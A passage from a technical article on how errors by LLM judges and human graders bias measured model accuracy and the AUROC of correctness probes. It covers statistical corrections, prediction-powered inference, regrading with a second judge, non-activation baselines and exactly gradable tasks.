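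The table applies the formula to 1,000 judged answers and a separate random sample of 200 human-labeled answers, 120 right and 80 wrong.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 61% | 3.0 points |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 60% | 3.6 points |
| Corrected, error rates estimated from 200 answers | 60% | 5.5 points |
| Same, with unlimited judged answers | 60% | 4.1 points |
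| 200 human labels, no judge | 60% | 6.8 points |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest interval only because it doesn't account for the judge's errors. Correcting for them nearly doubles the width, and grading more answers with the judge can't narrow the interval below about ±4.1 points.

The judge in this example is still worth using, but many real judges are not. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro and 56 on MMMU-Pro, a test with images. They calculated whether correcting the judge's verdicts would take fewer human labels than having people label random answers. It would in only six of the MMLU-Pro pairings and none of the MMMU-Pro ones. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would take four times as many human labels as using no judge. GPT-5.5 was right on about 80% of the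 questions, so a judge that accepted nearly every answer would also have had high accuracy.

Even in the six favourable pairings, the judge's running costs can cancel the saving. The judge is cheaper only if a human label costs more than a break-even price, which Choi and colleagues calculate at $0.09 to $21.55 across the six. Their calculation favours the judges by leaving out the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers for people to label. But their judges were given no reference answer. A judge that compares a trivia answer with a reference has an easier task and should do better.

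Researchers can also make direct human labelling more efficient. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then drew a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample. Drawing equally from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in the high-confidence groups. Proportional sampling can help even when the stated confidence is inaccurate, as long as the groups differ in accuracy, and a probe's score could be used instead.

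### Correcting an AUROC

The formula for independent errors can also run backwards:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\hat{A} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1}.$$

With a PPV of 0.905 and an NPV of 0.947, a measured AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.85 after correction. Both values are easy to estimate because the researcher already knows which answers the grader accepted. People label a random sample of the accepted answers to estimate PPV and a random sample of the rejected ones to estimate NPV.

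A hundred labels of each kind would put the divisor between about 0.78 and 0.92, and the corrected AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88. Sampling error in a test set of 1,000 answers widens the AUROC range to roughly 0.81 to 0.90. The correction is much less useful on hard questions. If only a tenth of the answers are right, the same probe's measured AUROC is 0.68, and uncertainty about the grader alone puts the corrected value between 0.79 and 0.94.

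The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. With the first grader, for example, it would correct a measured AUROC of 0.95 to 1.03, above the maximum of 1. If sampling error doesn't explain this, either the error rates are wrong or the probe has learned to predict the grader's mistakes.

### Why correlated errors defeat both formulas

When the probe and the grader respond to the same property, the AUROC correction can move the measured value further from the true one. With the earlier grader that rejects many long correct answers, a probe that detects only length had a measured AUROC of 0.60 when its true AUROC was 0.50, and the correction raises the measured value to 0.625.

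The accuracy formula fails in a similar way when a researcher applies one set of error rates to two different conditions. In the steering example, measured accuracy fell to 52% only because the judge had become less sensitive. Correcting that figure with the old sensitivity gives 49%, which increases the false effect from 9 points to almost 11.

Estimating the grader's error rates separately in each condition solves the second problem but requires twice as many human labels. The first problem is harder to detect. A researcher can take the answers that people consider right and check whether the probe gives lower scores to those the grader rejected. But a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 rejects only about six of 120 right answers, so this test will detect only the strongest relationships between the probe's scores and the grader's errors.

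### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of reliable labels with a large set of automatic predictions. It can estimate accuracy without assuming that errors are independent.

1. The judge grades a large set of $N$ answers, and the researcher calculates the share it marks correct.
2. The researcher draws a random sample of $n$ further answers from the same source, and both the judge and a person grade them.
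3. For each answer in the sample, the researcher subtracts the judge's label from the person's. The result is 1 if the judge wrongly rejected the answer, −1 if it wrongly accepted it and 0 if the two agree.
4. The average of these differences estimates the judge's net error, and the researcher adds it to the share from the first step.

Written with $y$ for the person's label and $\hat{y}$ for the judge's,

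$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - \hat{y}_j).$$

Suppose again that the judge marks 61% of 1,000 answers correct. In the sample of 200, it wrongly rejects six answers and wrongly accepts eight. The average difference is −2/200, or −1 point, so the estimate is 60%. Its interval is about ±4.8 points, slightly narrower than the ±5.5 points from the Rogan-Gladen formula with the same labels.

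The method works even if the judge's errors fall mainly on long answers, because a random sample contains those errors in the right proportion. But it requires a truly random sample and correct human labels. A sample of disputed answers, like the one in *The Illusion of Progress*, would give a misleading correction unless the researcher reweighted it.

The same idea works for AUROC. On the human-labelled sample, the researcher calculates the probe's AUROC with the human labels and again with the grader's, subtracts the second from the first, and adds the difference to the AUROC from the large set. For the length detector, the large set might give 0.60, while the sample gives 0.61 with the grader's labels and 0.51 with the human ones. The corrected value is 0.60 − 0.10, or 0.50, which is the true value. With 200 human labels, an AUROC near 0.5 is accurate only to within about 0.08 either way,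 which is enough to detect a large distortion but not to tell which of two probes is better when they differ by 0.03.

A bad judge can make the basic version less precise than the human labels alone. If 60% of the answers are right and the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, this happens once the judge is wrong on more than 24% of answers. Choi and colleagues describe later versions, such as PPI++, that give the automatic labels less weight when they are less useful. They also cite work showing that choosing the weight from only a few human labels adds uncertainty. For the Rogan-Gladen approach, they cite papers that account for uncertainty about the judge in the final result, including Lee and colleagues' *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

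All of these methods correct only the probe's reported score. If the probe learned the grader's biases from its training labels, fixing it requires better labels or one of the modified losses described earlier.

### When the human labels are wrong

Every correction so far treats the person's label as the truth. Choi and colleagues work out what happens when it isn't. If people accept a share $s_H$ of right answers and a share $f_H$ of wrong ones, the share they mark correct differs from the true share by

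$$f_H(1-p) - (1 - s_H)\,p.$$

The agreement figures from Santilli and colleagues suggest that each set of human labels was wrong on about 4% of answers. If people mislabel 4% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones, the errors cancel in the share marked correct when half of the answers are right. When only 10% are right, people mark 13.2% correct. On those hard questions, independent human errors of this size would also lower a probe's measured AUROC to 0.75 if its true AUROC were 0.85.

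Human errors also distort the estimates of a judge's reliability. If half the answers are right and the human grades are wrong on 4% of them, independently of the judge, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 appears to have a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.87. A researcher who uses these estimates attributes some of the human errors to the judge and overcorrects, changing a measured AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 instead of 0.85.

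Choi and colleagues show how to recover the judge's real sensitivity and specificity when the human graders' error rates are known. Their method assumes that the graders and the judge err independently, given whether an answer is truly correct. A wrong reference answer misleads both, which breaks this assumption and makes the judge look more reliable than it is. If the graders' error rates are unknown, one label per answer isn't enough to determine true accuracy, so the researcher needs several labels per answer or experts to resolve the disagreements.

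### Grading again with a second judge

Researchers who can't afford enough human labels to correct for grading error can still test whether a result depends on doubtful labels by adding a second grader that is as different as possible from the first.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, does this for probes that detect harmful requests, and the procedure applies directly to correctness probes. Schwarz trained probes on the activations of five models to separate obviously harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test set, but when Schwarz tested them on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

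Wrong labels in the new pairs could have caused part of this drop. After finalizing all labels and scores, Schwarz had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the 900 requests in the four sets of pairs. The model labeled each request in a fresh session, without the original labels, the probes' scores or any description of the results. Its labels matched Schwarz's on 94.2% of requests.

Schwarz recalculated the results on two smaller sets. One excluded every pair in which the second judge contradicted a label, leaving 432 of 450. The stricter one kept only pairs in which the judge gave a clear matching label for both requests, leaving 402. No AUROC on the matched pairs changed by more than 0.023. If wrong labels had caused most of the drop, removing the disputed pairs should have reversed much of it.

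This is good evidence against scattered labelling mistakes, but it can't detect a mistake that both graders make. The second judge used the same written rules as Schwarz, and Schwarz points out that no second person labelled the pairs. When the judge saw both requests in a pair, it agreed that they had the same topic 92.9% of the time, but that they had a similar form only 72.1% of the time. So the labels seem sound, but there is weaker support for the claim that the pairs are closely matched.

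### Agreement on the quantity that matters

A second grader can also agree well on single answers but poorly on the quantity that a study analyses. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether each of two models had refused a request, in order to identify when the models differed. The judge agreed with people on each model's refusals (kappas of 0.93 and 0.72), but much less on whether the models differed (kappa of 0.27). In a sample of 109 requests, the judge found a difference in 15.6% and people found one in 2.8%.

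Weon and Kang then randomly removed some of the judge's reported differences until the rate matched the human rate, and repeated their analysis many times. The average effect hardly changed, from 0.101 to 0.106. But in 75% of the repetitions, too few differences remained for their procedure to reach any conclusion, and only 0.5% reproduced the original verdict. A researcher who looked only at the average would have thought the result was robust.

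A second grader is useful only if the model's answers have been saved. Weon and Kang read a random sample of 38 papers on systems that choose between language models and found that none had released the individual outputs. If a probe study releases its answers, labels and probe scores, anyone can repeat the comparison with another grader.

### Baselines that don't use activations

A probe's AUROC is easier to interpret when compared with that of a classifier that sees only the answer's length. In the example with the grader that rejects long correct answers, a probe trained on the grader's labels had a measured AUROC of 0.65, while the length-only classifier had 0.60. Length could therefore account for most of the probe's improvement over the chance level of 0.5.

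The next step is to group answers into bands of similar length and compare them only within each band. For the same probe, the measured AUROC is 0.60 among short answers and 0.57 among long ones, so the apparent 0.65 came partly from ranking short answers above long ones. Banding leaves fewer answers in each comparison and removes any real information in length, which Ielanskyi and colleagues found can be considerable. A drop within bands therefore shows that the probe depends on length, but determining whether that dependence is a mistake requires human labels.

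A classifier that uses only the words is a stronger baseline than length alone because it can pick up other surface features. Schwarz trained one classifier on words and another on short sequences of letters. On the broad test, they reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, almost as high as the probes, so the probes' near-perfect scores on that test were weak evidence that activations held anything beyond vocabulary. On the harder test of 70 matched pairs, the two text classifiers fell to 0.535 and 0.567, well below the probes.

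Weon and Kang look for another kind of overlap, where a score and its label come from the same piece of text. They had two small models answer questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and scored how differently the two responses began. When the score used only the first 50 characters, its AUROC was 0.697 against a label from string matching on those same characters, but 0.513 against judged correctness. When both the score and the string-matching label used 120 characters or more, the gap between the two AUROCs shrank from 0.184 to at most 0.045.

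In a related experiment on refusals, deleting the models' stock opening phrases lowered the score's AUROC against a keyword label from 0.866 to 0.596. Deleting the same amount of text at random lowered it by only 0.042, so the stock phrases explained most of the agreement between the score and the label. Researchers could test a correctness probe in the same way by deleting the final full stop or a standard opening from the answers, running the edited answers through the model again and checking whether the probe's score changes.

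### Counting the labels that would erase a result

A simple measure of how fragile a result is is the number of labels that would have to change to remove it. Suppose probe A matches the grader on 80% of 1,000 answers and probe B on 77%, a lead of 30 answers. Changing the label of an answer where only A matches the grader lowers A's count of matches by one and raises B's by one, so fifteen such changes would make the probes equal.

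The bound from Amit and colleagues gives a lower limit on how many label changes it would take to erase one probe's AUROC lead over another. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, changing one label moves each probe's AUROC by at most about 0.002. The same change could lower the leading probe's AUROC and raise the other's, shrinking the lead by up to about 0.004, so erasing a lead of 0.03 takes at least eight changes. The actual number depends on the probes' scores, and a program can approximate it by repeatedly changing whichever label reduces the lead most.

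These counts describe the worst case, since real errors rarely all favour the same probe. They are most useful when compared with an estimate of how many labels are wrong. A judge that errs on 4% of answers mislabels about 40 in 1,000, which is more than enough to erase either lead if the errors mostly favour the leading probe. Those 40 errors could not overturn a result that would take 200 changed labels to reverse.

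### Tasks that need no judgment

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by choosing tasks with only one acceptable output, like the matrix multiplications in Amit and colleagues' benchmark. Grading then only requires comparing two outputs, which rules out errors from people writing wrong reference answers or judges misreading paraphrases.

The same principle can protect test items that contain deliberate errors. Ballı used a program to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, but had it silently skip 20 to imitate a fault. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20, without anyone reading them or calling a model. The test was easy because a skipped sentence is identical to its original. The comparison would not catch a program that replaced a number with another acceptable one.

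Outputs still need to be checked when the answers are fixed, because the model can run out of tokens or ignore the required format, as the missing replies from Claude Sonnet 5 show. A strict format can also change what a probe reads. If every reply ends in the same closing bracket, a probe on the last token can't detect truncation from the token itself, but the activations at that bracket may also contain less information about the answer than those at the end of a sentence.

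The main objection is that these tasks may not represent the questions people care about. A model that multiplies matrices wrongly has made a calculation error, while one that gives the wrong capital usually lacks a fact, and a probe that detects the first kind of error may not detect the second. Tasks with a single acceptable output also exclude answers that are vague, partly right or right in an unexpected way, which are the hardest to grade.

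One way to check for grading error is to run the same probing method on matrix multiplication, where grading is exact, and on open questions. If the method works on matrix multiplication, it can detect at least one kind of real error. Researchers still need to check a high score on open questions against a sample of human labels, because the probe can predict the grader's verdicts there rather than correctness.
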